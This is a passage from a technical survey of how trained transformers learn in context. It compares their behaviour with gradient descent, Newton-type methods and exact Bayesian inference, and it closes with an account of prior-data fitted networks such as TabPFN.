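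Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. A looped network that applied one layer twice matched two steps of GD++, the variant that also shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Averaging its trained weights with the constructed ones again did not hurt performance. For five layers with separate weights, GD++ matched the network's predictions almost perfectly once the researchers had tuned a step size and a shrinkage factor for each layer, ten numbers in all. However, averaging the weights increased the loss. A more elaborate correction for rescaling might fix this, but von Oswald and colleagues did not find one. The evidence that the five-layer network runs GD++ therefore comes mostly from its outputs.

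They also tested a nonlinear task, in which each prompt contained ten points on a sine wave of unknown amplitude and phase. A feed-forward layer with 160 hidden units transformed the inputs, and a linear attention layer then made the prediction. They compared this network with one whose attention layer was constrained to take exactly one gradient step on features learned in training. The two networks made similar predictions before and after the attention layer, which suggests that the unconstrained layer was also taking a gradient step on learned features.

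### A six-layer network in 16 numbers per head

The same group's *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* moved from labelled examples to sequences. In the simplest task, each element of a sequence is the previous one multiplied by a matrix that rotates or reflects it, plus noise. Every sequence has a new random matrix, so a network cannot succeed by memorizing one. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single linear attention layer learned the one-step construction almost exactly. They could match the layer's outputs perfectly with a gradient step by choosing its step size and starting weights.

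The weight matrices of a trained six-layer linear network also had a simple structure, with each block close to a single number times the identity matrix. Keeping only that number for each block reduced the description of each attention head from 3,200 parameters to 16, or 0.5% of the original number. The compressed network had nearly the same loss as the original, and averaging the compressed and original weights changed the loss very little.

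This result shows that the network treats all input coordinates alike and combines them in only a few ways, but it does not identify the algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues found the compressed formula hard to interpret as optimization or to connect exactly with their construction, so they examined the network's intermediate results instead.

### Probes for intermediate results

A linear probe is a linear model trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activations. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one set of probes to recover the next element of the sequence. If each layer takes another step towards a better prediction, these probes should be more accurate in later layers. They trained a second set to recover the preconditioned input that their many-layer construction computes before its final gradient step, such as the 3/5 that replaces the query 3 in the sequence 1, 2, 3. Both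 sets became more accurate in later layers and with longer contexts. The researchers concluded that the network combines descent on the inner objective with gradual preconditioning.

Akyürek and colleagues had already probed softmax transformers trained on linear regression with four-dimensional inputs. They looked for two quantities, the sum of each input times its label and the least-squares weight vector. For the one-dimensional examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), the sum is 8 and the weight is 1.6. The probes could read the sum from around layer 7 and the weights from around layer 12, the order in which an algorithm would compute them. Probes that were small neural networks recovered both quantities better than linear probes did, so the trained transformers store them in a less direct form than the theoretical constructions do.

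A powerful probe might calculate the answer itself from traces of the examples. To check for this, Akyürek and colleagues tried probes on the input layer, which failed, so the raw prompt was not enough. They also trained control networks on prompts that all used the same weight vector, which removed the need to learn in context. Probes recovered the sum much less accurately from these networks.

A successful probe shows only that a quantity is present in the activations, not that the network uses it. The probes for the next element are especially weak evidence, because any network that gradually improves its prediction will make the next element easier to read in later layers, whatever its method. The preconditioned input is more informative, since few algorithms would compute it. To show that the network uses this quantity, an experimenter would have to change it inside the network and check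 that the prediction changes as the proposed algorithm requires.

### Standard transformers and token binding

Most of the evidence about weights comes from linear attention with specially prepared tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues next trained standard transformers, with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, on sequences with one element per token. Their theory predicts that such a network must first combine neighbouring elements, a step they call token binding.

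The first layer of a seven-layer network did this. At position 50, a linear probe could recover element 49 almost perfectly from the layer's output, but not elements from much earlier. The layer attended to the current and previous positions, whatever they contained. When each element revealed only part of the system's state, so that a good prediction needed a longer history, the probe could recover elements 46 to 49.

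In their earlier paper, von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer softmax network on prompts with inputs and labels in separate tokens. The network matched one step of gradient descent, not two, as expected if the first layer only joins each input to its label. During training, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the neighbouring token shortly before the network's error dropped to the level of gradient descent.

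Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether softmax attention in the later layers behaved like the linear attention in their theory. They trained a linear layer to reproduce the outputs of one softmax layer, swapped it in and measured the loss. When the inputs had enough dimensions, replacing any layer from the second onwards made little difference. Replacing the first layer raised the loss much more, which fits its role in copying, since precise copying needs the softmax. This test is stronger evidence than a probe because it changes the network and measures the effect.

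They also compared whole networks with their many-layer construction. As the context grew, the error of a three-layer transformer fell in almost the same way as that of three steps of the constructed algorithm, and a seven-layer transformer matched seven steps equally well. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for its own best performance, not to imitate the network, so the match did not come from curve fitting. But the comparison covers only error curves, and another algorithm that used seven layers equally well could produce a similar curve.

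### Least squares against similarity-weighted copying

Induction heads suggest a different account of the later layers. An induction head is a two-layer attention circuit that finds earlier tokens like the current one and copies what followed them. For sequences of vectors, the equivalent prediction is an average of earlier elements, weighted by how similar each one's predecessor is to the current element. The circuit's first layer performs the same token binding, but its second layer uses the softmax to pick out the best matches.

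Von Oswald and colleagues compared this copying method with regularized least squares as the number of input dimensions grew, lengthening the sequences in proportion. They tuned its sharpness separately for each number of dimensions. The error of least squares barely changed, while copying became steadily worse. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a sequence of moderate length rarely contains a close match. Least squares does not need one, because it estimates a single matrix from all the elements.

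This experiment compared two algorithms and did not measure a transformer directly. It shows that copying would work poorly on high-dimensional versions of the task. The evidence that trained networks don't copy comes from the layer replacements and the match with the constructed algorithm. Copying may work much better on other data, especially text with many exact repetitions.

### Early ascent

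Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks on sequences, then tested them on a new task, linear regression, without changing their weights. Each prompt listed examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, with every label equal to its input multiplied by a fixed matrix. The error of a seven-layer transformer fell as the prompt grew longer, so the learned algorithm carried over to some extent. But the error rose briefly near the start of the prompt and did not reach the best possible level. Large language models sometimes show the same initial rise, known as early ascent.

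The researchers traced the rise to token binding. The first layer joins every element to the one before it, which is correct for the training sequences. In a regression prompt, this correctly joins each input to its label but also joins each label to the next, unrelated input, so a prompt with n examples produces n − 1 false input–target pairs.

A single false pair can make the prediction much worse. Suppose every label is the negative of its input, and the prompt is 0.5, −0.5, followed by the query 2. The true pair is 0.5 → −0.5 and the false one is −0.5 → 2. Least squares on both gives a weight of (−0.25 − 1)/(0.25 + 0.25) = −2.5 and predicts −5. The correct answer is −2, so ignoring the examples and predicting zero would have given a smaller error.

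The false pairs have no consistent relation between input and target, so their effects on the gradient average out in a long prompt. But they still make up about half the data, and inputs and labels in this experiment have the same scale, so an unregularized least-squares fit to all the pairs converges to half the correct weight. That explains why more examples help but never lead to the right answer.

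Von Oswald and colleagues checked this explanation by running ordinary least squares on all neighbouring pairs, without a transformer. The regression's error followed a similar curve, including the early rise. They also improved the transformer's predictions considerably by inserting a separator token after each label and training only that token's vector. Adding a learned prefix to the prompt helped further.

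If this account is right, early ascent is a small, concrete case of an inner objective that suits training but fits a new task badly. The inner objective is to predict each element from the one before it. During training, every neighbouring pair is a genuine example, so pursuing it also lowers the base objective. On a regression prompt, the model still carries out the same procedure competently, but it fits the wrong pairs. This failure can occur even when the inner objective concerns only the numbers in the prompt.

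### Gradient descent or Newton's method

Researchers disagree about which optimization algorithm deep networks learn for linear regression. The main alternative to gradient descent is a form of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), the best weight is 8/5. Newton's iteration estimates 1/5 by repeatedly replacing a guess m with 2m − 5m², then multiplies the result by 8. Starting from m = 0.1, it gives the same first two weights as gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, then converges faster.

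| Step | Weight by gradient descent | Weight by Newton's iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.594 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 1.59998 |
| Limit | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Each gradient step halves the remaining error. If the error is measured as a fraction of the correct weight, each step of Newton's iteration squares it, so it goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. The number of gradient steps needed to reach the same error doubles with each Newton step. Methods that converge this fast are usually second-order, meaning they use curvature.

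Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this difference in speed to test a 12-layer softmax transformer with 20-dimensional inputs in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They trained a separate linear readout after every layer to get a prediction at each depth. For each layer, they then found how many steps of each algorithm gave errors most similar to the network's. Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer matched about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

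Fu and colleagues separated the algorithms further with a harder task. They drew inputs with a variance of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half, choosing the directions at random for each prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer matched about 21 Newton iterations, the same as on ordinary inputs. A fixed preconditioner could not have solved the problem, because the directions that needed rescaling changed with every prompt.

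These results are strong evidence against plain gradient descent in this network, but they do not show that it uses Newton's iteration in particular. BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, matched the layers in a similar way, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can carry out k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers. That construction fits only four iterations into 12 layers, but the trained network matched about 21, so training must have found a more compact method.

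In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024), Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues narrowed the dispute by proving that GD++ can itself converge at a second-order rate. Each layer takes a gradient step, but the repeated changes to the inputs correct for curvature. Suppose the inputs have variances of 1.1 and 0.9 in two directions. Multiplying the inputs in each direction by one minus a third of that direction's variance changes the variances to 0.4412 and 0.4410, so a single layer shrinks the difference from 22% to 0.05%. Once the variances are equal, one gradient step of the right size solves the problem. The theorem shows that suitable step sizes and shrinkage factors exist, but not that training always finds them.

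Plain gradient descent with a fixed step size therefore describes single linear layers well, but not deep networks. GD++ and Newton's iteration both explain the speed of deep networks. For small linear networks, the evidence favours GD++, which reproduces their predictions with a few tuned numbers and also matches the weights of looped networks. For softmax networks like Fu and colleagues', the evidence is mostly about predictions, which both algorithms can match. A network's architecture doesn't show which algorithm it uses either, since Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that two linear attention layers are enough for one Newton step of matrix inversion.

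Changing the training task can produce an algorithm that is neither of these. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on prompts with different amounts of label noise, without revealing the amount, so the best ridge penalty differed from prompt to prompt. The trained networks outperformed GD++, which behaved as if every prompt had the same noise level, and several baselines based on exact ridge regression. Their weights implemented a variant of gradient descent with a term like momentum, which carries part of earlier steps forward. The networks also rescaled predictions according to the total size of the labels, which tends to be larger when there is more noise. Networks restricted to diagonal weight matrices, with only four parameters per layer, performed about as well as unrestricted ones.

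### Recent work and differences between training runs

The question remained open in 2026. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that a transformer with linear attention mainly learned to calculate the closed-form solution rather than the steps of gradient descent. Linear attention cannot divide, so such a network can only approximate the closed form. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) points out that gradient descent performs the division implicitly. Predictions alone may therefore not distinguish a direct approximation from a few well-chosen iterations of gradient descent.

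Other recent papers extend the descent account to new settings. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax transformers may learn to classify by gradient descent with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) links logistic regression, a standard classification method, to gradient steps whose length does not depend on the size of the gradient. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) cites a proof that a trained softmax network with several attention heads performs ridge regression when all its tasks share a fixed set of features.

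Transformers may also learn different algorithms for the same task. The paper on logistic regression describes a 2024 study of adversarial attacks (small prompt changes designed to cause large errors) on networks trained for linear regression. Attacks designed for one network often failed on another that differed only in its random seed, and they transferred poorly between transformers and classical algorithms. So networks that agree on ordinary prompts can respond differently to unusual ones, and tests on prompts from the training distribution would miss the difference.

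## Comparisons with exact Bayesian inference

On some artificial tasks, researchers can calculate the exact posterior predictive and measure how far a trained network's predictions are from it. One measure is the network's average log loss minus that of the exact Bayesian predictor on the same sequences, which Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, calls the Bayes gap. The gap is in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

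### How gradient descent and Bayesian updating fit together

Gradient descent is a procedure and the posterior predictive is an answer, so a single network can fit both descriptions. Linear regression shows how they meet. Suppose each label is wx plus normally distributed noise of variance σ², and the prior for w is normal with mean zero and variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior density is, up to a constant,

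−(1/2σ²) Σ (y − wx)² − w²/2τ²

Multiplying the log posterior by −σ² gives, up to a constant, ½ Σ (y − wx)² + ½(σ²/τ²)w², which is the squared error plus a ridge penalty. The posterior is normal, so its peak is also its mean, and ridge regression gives the posterior mean. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), with noise variance equal to prior variance, the posterior mean is 8/(5 + 1), or about 1.33.

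Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 passes the posterior mean of 1.33 between its second and third steps (1.2 and 1.4), so stopping early has much the same effect as a prior that favours small weights. With several input dimensions, the match is only approximate. If the squared inputs add up to 5 in one direction and 1 in another, ridge regression keeps 5/6 of the least-squares weight in the first direction and half of it in the second. Gradient descent reaches 5/6 in the first direction after about 2.6 steps but needs about 6.6 steps to reach half in the second. Gradient descent on the penalized error does converge to the exact posterior mean.

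An estimate of w alone leaves out the width of the posterior. In the example, w has a posterior variance of σ²/6, so the label at x = 3 has a predictive mean of 4 and a variance of 9σ²/6 + σ² = 2.5σ². A network trained on squared error needs to output only the mean, whereas log loss also penalizes a wrong variance.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, compared a transformer's whole predictive distribution with the exact Bayesian one. They trained a small transformer to assign a probability to each of 41 ranges of the next label, given six noisy examples of a three-dimensional linear function. Its distribution was close to the exact one, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence from it of 0.034 nats (about 0.05 bits), compared with 0.22 nats for a feed-forward network of similar size.

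### Belief states inside small networks

In Ortega and colleagues' recurrent coin predictor, the memory resembled the counts of heads and tails that a Bayesian predictor needs. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to more prediction tasks and to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among gambles with unknown odds. Their trained networks behaved much like Bayes-optimal agents. The researchers also mapped internal states between the networks and the Bayes-optimal agents, and found that one could approximately simulate the other.

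Counting outcomes is no longer enough when their source can change. Suppose someone tosses one of two coins, A and B, which land heads with probability 0.8 and 0.2, and swaps coins with probability 0.1 after each toss. Both coins are equally likely at first. After one head, the probability that it came from coin A is 0.8. Allowing for a swap, the probability that coin A is tossed next is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the probability of another head is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. If the second toss is a tail instead, the probability that it came from coin A is 0.42. If the tail had come first and the head second, the probability that the second toss came from coin A would be 0.58, although the counts are the same.

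In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on tokens from hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random and determines the probability of each token. The probabilities of the hidden states given the tokens so far make up the belief state, which they looked for in the transformers' activations. With three hidden states, each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle, and for one of the hidden Markov models the possible belief states form a fractal. A linear map from the residual stream reproduced this fractal. The activations also contained information about tokens beyond the next one, although the transformers were trained only to predict the next token. As with other probes, these results do not show that the network uses the information.

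Agarwal and colleagues measured how closely a transformer with 2.7 million parameters matched exact Bayesian inference. Each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states. The transformer received the model's probabilities at the start, so it had to track the hidden state but did not have to learn the model. The researchers compared the entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, with the exact value. Over the 20 positions used in training, the average error was 0.000075 bits. Two different predictions can have the same entropy, so the researchers also compared the full distributions, which diverged from the exact ones by only 0.00011 nats.

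That accuracy depended on details of the network, even though the training loss rewards all these networks for the same posterior. In the paper's comparison of architectures, another transformer of almost the same size had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, was nearly exact on a simpler task that required ruling out outputs that had already appeared, but its error on hidden Markov models was 0.41 bits. Mamba, a newer recurrent design, had an error of 0.024 bits on hidden Markov models, and its final activations fell into five clusters, one for each hidden state.

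The most accurate transformer did worse on longer sequences, although the exact update is the same at every position. Its error rose to 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 predictions and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. Agarwal and colleagues take the gradual increase, with no jump after position 20, as evidence that the network learned a rule that works at any position. They also trained a version without attention in its top two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits at length 50, where the largest possible entropy is 2.32 bits. Accuracy at the training length was therefore a poor guide to accuracy on longer sequences.

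### Choosing between kinds of task

A prompt may leave open both the kind of task and its details. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to language models. In their theory, every training document has a latent concept, a hidden variable that governs its text, and the examples in a prompt are evidence about the concept they share. Their guarantees apply to data from a mixture of hidden Markov models and hold as the number of examples grows.

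Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on mixtures of function families. Where they could calculate the Bayesian predictor for the mixture, large enough networks closely matched it. Some networks also learned functions from families absent from training, which required departing from the Bayesian predictor for the training mixture.

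In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), the exact probability of each family of rules can be calculated after every example. One experiment uses 16 symbols arranged in a circle. Half of the training sequences follow a rotation, which moves every symbol the same number of places, and half follow an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. The first input–output pair does not distinguish the two families. If the second pair fits the same rotation, its output has probability 1 under the rotation family and 1/15 under the arbitrary family, so the odds of a rotation become 15 to 1, a probability of 0.94. A third matching pair multiplies the odds by 14, which raises the probability to 0.995.

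With fixed symbols, a transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned this inference. The entropy of its predictions was within 0.12 bits of the exact value on average, and a 152-million-parameter version came within 0.005 bits. When a later pair contradicted the rotation, the small network dropped it in one step, as Bayes' rule requires.

Dalal and colleagues then relabelled the symbols at random in every sequence and listed the new order in a header. The Bayesian answer is the same up to the relabelling, but the network's error rose to 1.28 bits. It still learned to rule out outputs that had already appeared but did not learn to recognize rotations. A network with 316 million parameters had an error of 1.17 bits, and training a 25-million-parameter version for more than three times as long made no difference.

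These networks failed on the same kind of sequences they were trained on, so unfamiliar data cannot explain the failure. The researchers traced it to combining two skills. A transformer trained only to translate symbols with the header reached 100% accuracy within 1,500 steps. Another, trained to translate a symbol and then move it around the circle, reached only 18.6% after 150,000 steps (guessing would give 6.25%). The posterior minimizes the training loss in both versions of the task, but gradient descent found a good approximation to it only for translation alone.

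Relabelling did not worsen the network's performance when telling the families apart required no arithmetic. In one experiment, the special family consisted of mappings that pair up the symbols, so that if A leads to B, then B leads to A. A network can check this by looking for earlier occurrences of the same symbols. The small transformer came within 0.01 bits of the exact entropy whether or not the labels changed. It also learned to tell such mappings from ones that link symbols in cycles of three. Neither of these two families contains the other, so the network could not have succeeded by always preferring a special case to a general one.

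### When the training tasks are limited

Most of the experiments so far drew a new task for almost every training sequence. If training reuses a limited set of tasks, the prior could either cover only those tasks or be the wider distribution they came from. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which prior better describes a trained transformer. They drew M eight-dimensional weight vectors from a standard normal distribution and built each training sequence from one of them, with up to 16 noisy examples.

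The predictor with the lowest training loss is a weighted average of the M stored vectors. Each vector's weight is proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the vector's total squared error on the examples so far. For new vectors from the same normal distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression.

An example with two training tasks shows how much the memorizing predictor and ridge regression can differ. Suppose training used only the weights −1 and 1, with noise of variance 1. On the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), the total squared error is 2 for the weight 1 and 34 for the weight −1. The weight 1 is therefore about nine million times as probable, and the memorizing predictor predicts almost exactly 3 at x = 3. Ridge regression predicts 4. More examples from a line with slope 1.6 would bring ridge regression closer to the truth, but would only increase the probability that the memorizing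 predictor assigns to slope 1.

With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' eight-layer transformer performed like the memorizing predictor, which was excellent on tasks seen in training and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks grew further, the transformer approached ridge regression much faster than the memorizing predictor did.

The researchers then trained on more sequences from the same tasks. This should favour the memorizing predictor, which has the lower training loss. When the number of training tasks was below a threshold, somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, the extra training did move the network away from ridge regression. Above the threshold, it brought the network's predictions closer to ridge regression, on both new tasks and training tasks. At 32,768 tasks, the standard run of 128 million sequences had already repeated each task about 3,900 times, so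 the network had many chances to memorize them.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether too little training explained the result by training a smaller network for up to two million steps. Its threshold was lower, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and stayed the same in the longer runs. Below the threshold, the network first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it, whereas above the threshold it kept approaching until training ended. Imprecise memory does not explain the result either, because the transformer also outperformed a predictor that blurred each stored task into a small cloud of similar ones, even with the blur that worked best on new tasks.

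The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of input dimensions doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. This growth is modest compared with the number of tasks needed to cover all directions, which grows exponentially with dimension. Weight decay on the network's own weights lowered the threshold. Adding layers or width to the small network raised it, as expected if memorizing takes capacity.

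The behaviour above the threshold, which the paper's title calls non-Bayesian, is non-Bayesian only relative to the training tasks. Ridge regression is the exact Bayesian answer under a normal prior over all tasks. A network above the threshold therefore behaves as if its prior were broader than the set of training tasks, and its training loss is slightly higher as a result.

#### A trade-off between loss and complexity

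Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch by treating training itself as a choice between a memorizing and a generalizing predictor. A predictor gains favour if it fits the training data well and loses favour if it is complex. After N training steps on D tasks, the log-odds in favour of memorizing are

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

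Here ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average training loss, and ΔK(D)^β is its extra complexity. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the network's predictions. The model's forecast is a weighted average of the two predictors, and a logistic function turns η into the memorizing predictor's weight, which lies between 0 and 1. This weight is one half at η = 0 and about 88% at η = 2.

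Early in training N is small, so the simpler, generalizing predictor dominates. As N grows, the loss term can overtake the complexity term, and the network switches to memorizing. More tasks delay the switch because there is more to store and memorizing has a smaller loss advantage. If α were ½, doubling the complexity term and halving the loss advantage would make the switch happen sixteen times later.

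Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, a classification task and an urn task, which extends the coin to several outcomes. It explained about 97% of the variation in the networks' regression predictions, and it did about as well on the other two tasks by other measures. Wider networks had a smaller fitted complexity penalty and memorized more, which is consistent with the effect of capacity that Raventós and colleagues found.

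The formula describes a network's outputs and does not identify two separate mechanisms inside it. Its measure of complexity is also indirect. The researchers compressed each predictor's code and data and used the smallest resulting file size, which they acknowledge may not reflect how hard the predictor is for a transformer to implement.

The two papers disagree about very long training. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly towards memorizing even when there were many tasks. They suggest that above Raventós and colleagues' threshold, the switch to memorizing may just take longer than anyone trained. But they add that it could take infinitely long if the two predictors give nearly the same answers. No finite experiment can settle whether a network above the threshold would eventually memorize, though Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of it in runs four times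 as long.

For richer data, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares the losses of four Bayesian predictors, two that memorize and two that generalize. As the number of tasks or the sequence length grows, the loss of one generalizing predictor falls below that of one memorizing predictor. The paper adds that architectural limits could change this ordering in a real network.

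### Hidden structure and unfamiliar sources

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) used the exact Bayesian predictor to forecast how transformers would respond to changes in the source. They first trained one network on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias. After three heads and one tail, the exact predictor for the first kind of coin gives heads a probability of 13/17, or about 0.76, while the exact predictor for the second gives 2/3. On test coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the exact predictors.

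In a harder source, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of values that change independently of each other, and a new random table in every sequence hides which symbol stands for which pair. A predictor that discovers the pairs needs fewer observations. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor's loss was 0.038 bits higher than that of a predictor told the source's parameters. By the same measure, the excess loss was 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Two-layer transformers did slightly worse, at 0.134 and 0.143 bits, but eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits.

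These networks handled labels that changed in every sequence, as Dalal and colleagues' networks did when the families required no arithmetic. The larger transformers also had more training and a different training schedule, so the experiment does not show whether size, amount of training or schedule closed the gap.

Feder and Urbanke then tested trained networks on sources outside the training family. One network had learned a source with 64 symbols and a fixed table of pairs, and the researchers shuffled the symbols without telling it. The exact predictor for the training family can only model two independent values, so on the shuffled source it pays a cost that no amount of data removes:

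H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

Here U and V are the current values, U′ and V′ are the next ones, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. For instance, if U′ is a fair coin toss and V′ always equals U′, the formula gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit per token. In one of the tests, the formula predicted an extra loss of 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the extra loss was 2.299 bits for the exact Bayesian predictor, which had the wrong set of hypotheses, and 2.309 bits for the transformer. Both were very wrong, by almost the same amount.

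Another test changed the source partway through a sequence. A Bayesian predictor that assumes a constant source adapts slowly, because it still counts the old data as evidence. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 91/102, or about 0.89. If a coin that always lands tails then replaces the first, the prediction takes 80 more tosses to fall to ½. Feder and Urbanke replaced the source's transition probabilities after 256 tokens, and the transformer's loss closely followed the exact predictor's through the jump and the slow recovery. Replacing the probabilities for both values increased the loss by 0.350 bits, about twice the 0.173 bits for replacing one, as the Bayesian analysis predicts. The doubling is weaker evidence than the matching recovery, because any predictor that treats the two values separately but in the same way would also show the doubling.

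Two further tests used sources from the training family. When a symbol appeared for the first time, transformers used what had followed other symbols if the family made that informative, and otherwise predicted almost uniformly. Feder and Urbanke also compared a network trained on ordered sequences with one trained on shuffled copies. In one setting, access to the order of the tokens reduced the transformer's loss by 0.263 bits and the Bayesian predictor's by 0.262 bits. The experiments used at most 64 symbols and 26 million parameters, and Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

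On some unfamiliar inputs, networks depart from the Bayesian predictor. Garg and colleagues' transformer did so when the inputs were tripled, a change that does not affect the accuracy of exact inference because the posterior takes the inputs as given. If the examples are independent, the exact posterior does not depend on their order, but Fan points out that a transformer encodes positions, so order can affect its predictions. Researchers have tested language models for the martingale property, a related consistency requirement.

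## Networks built to do Bayesian inference

Engineers also train networks specifically to do Bayesian inference, and some are widely used in practice. They are the existing systems most similar to the inference network in a design like Scientist AI.

### Prior-data fitted networks

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the prior-data fitted network, or PFN. To train one, an engineer writes a program that samples from the task prior. Each training step then has five parts:

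1. The program draws a task, such as a line with a random slope.
2. It uses the task to generate a dataset of inputs and labels.
3. It divides the dataset into a context, which keeps its labels, and some held-out points.
4. The network reads the context and the held-out inputs, and outputs a probability distribution for each held-out label.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to lower the log loss on the true held-out labels.

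As *ZEUS* (2025) notes, lowering this loss moves the network's predictions towards the posterior predictive, just as it does for the coin predictor.

The prior only has to be something a program can sample from, so the engineer can use priors that would be hopeless to handle by hand. Müller and colleagues mention random neural networks, polynomials and even random computer programs. They report that PFNs approximated the posterior predictive of Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks orders of magnitude faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo or variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. (A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, defined by how similar the function's values are at any two inputs. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights.)

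*α-PFN* (2026) points out that a PFN makes predictions without gradient descent. This is true of the network's weights, which stay fixed, but it leaves open whether the layers carry out some kind of descent on quantities in the residual stream.

### TabPFN

The best-known PFN, TabPFN, works on tables. A user supplies rows with known labels, such as patients' measurements with their diagnoses, followed by rows without labels. TabPFN predicts the missing labels in a forward pass, without training on that table.

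TabPFN's prior is a distribution over structural causal models, which compute each variable from its causes plus noise. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN was pretrained on about 130 million synthetic datasets. The company that develops TabPFN, Prior Labs, has released several versions.

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 or 11 |
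| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 or 10 |
| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 or 58 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 |

Where the table gives two parameter counts, the first is for predicting categories and the second for predicting numbers. A model cannot always handle its maximum number of rows and its maximum number of columns in the same table. According to its paper *TabPFN-3* (2026), Prior Labs validated that version on a million rows only for tables with up to 200 columns.

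The newest results come from the model's developer, Prior Labs. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports first place among 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark of 51 datasets. The winning variant, which uses extra computation on each prediction, beat the best rival tabular network on 57% of the data splits and the best conventional method on 96%.

TabPFN-3.5 also came first overall on BeyondArena, a benchmark with more difficult data, but conventional neural networks tuned and combined for each dataset did better on three kinds of table: very large tables, tables whose test rows come later in time than the labelled rows, and tables whose test rows come from a new group, such as another hospital. For the last two kinds, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of the other methods on tables with at most 100,000 rows.

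None of these rankings measures how close TabPFN's answers are to the posterior predictive. Good predictions on real tables require a realistic prior as well as accurate inference. Prior Labs changed the prior, the architecture and the size of the network together in TabPFN-3.5, so the gain over TabPFN-3 does not show that inference improved.

### Posteriors over parameters

A PFN outputs a distribution over labels and need not represent any parameters of the task. Scientists often want the parameters themselves. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) describes three approaches, using the example of objects moving on different planets. In parametric amortization, an engineer fixes the equations of motion and trains a network to infer a planet's gravitational constant from observations. In implicit amortization, as in a PFN, a network predicts the motion directly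 from the observations. In explicit amortization, one learned part summarizes the observations and another uses the summary to predict the motion.

Mittal and colleagues list Reuter and colleagues (2025) among the researchers who train networks to approximate a whole posterior over parameters. They also cite a separate 2025 paper by Mittal and others on choosing between a single estimate and a full distribution.

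The choice between a point estimate and posterior samples matters most when different parameter values fit the data equally well. Suppose each label is w² plus a little noise, the prior for w is symmetric around zero, and the observed label is 4. The posterior has one peak near 2 and another near −2. A network trained to estimate w with the smallest squared error outputs 0, which fits the data badly. A network that outputs posterior samples gives values near 2 about half the time and near −2 the rest.

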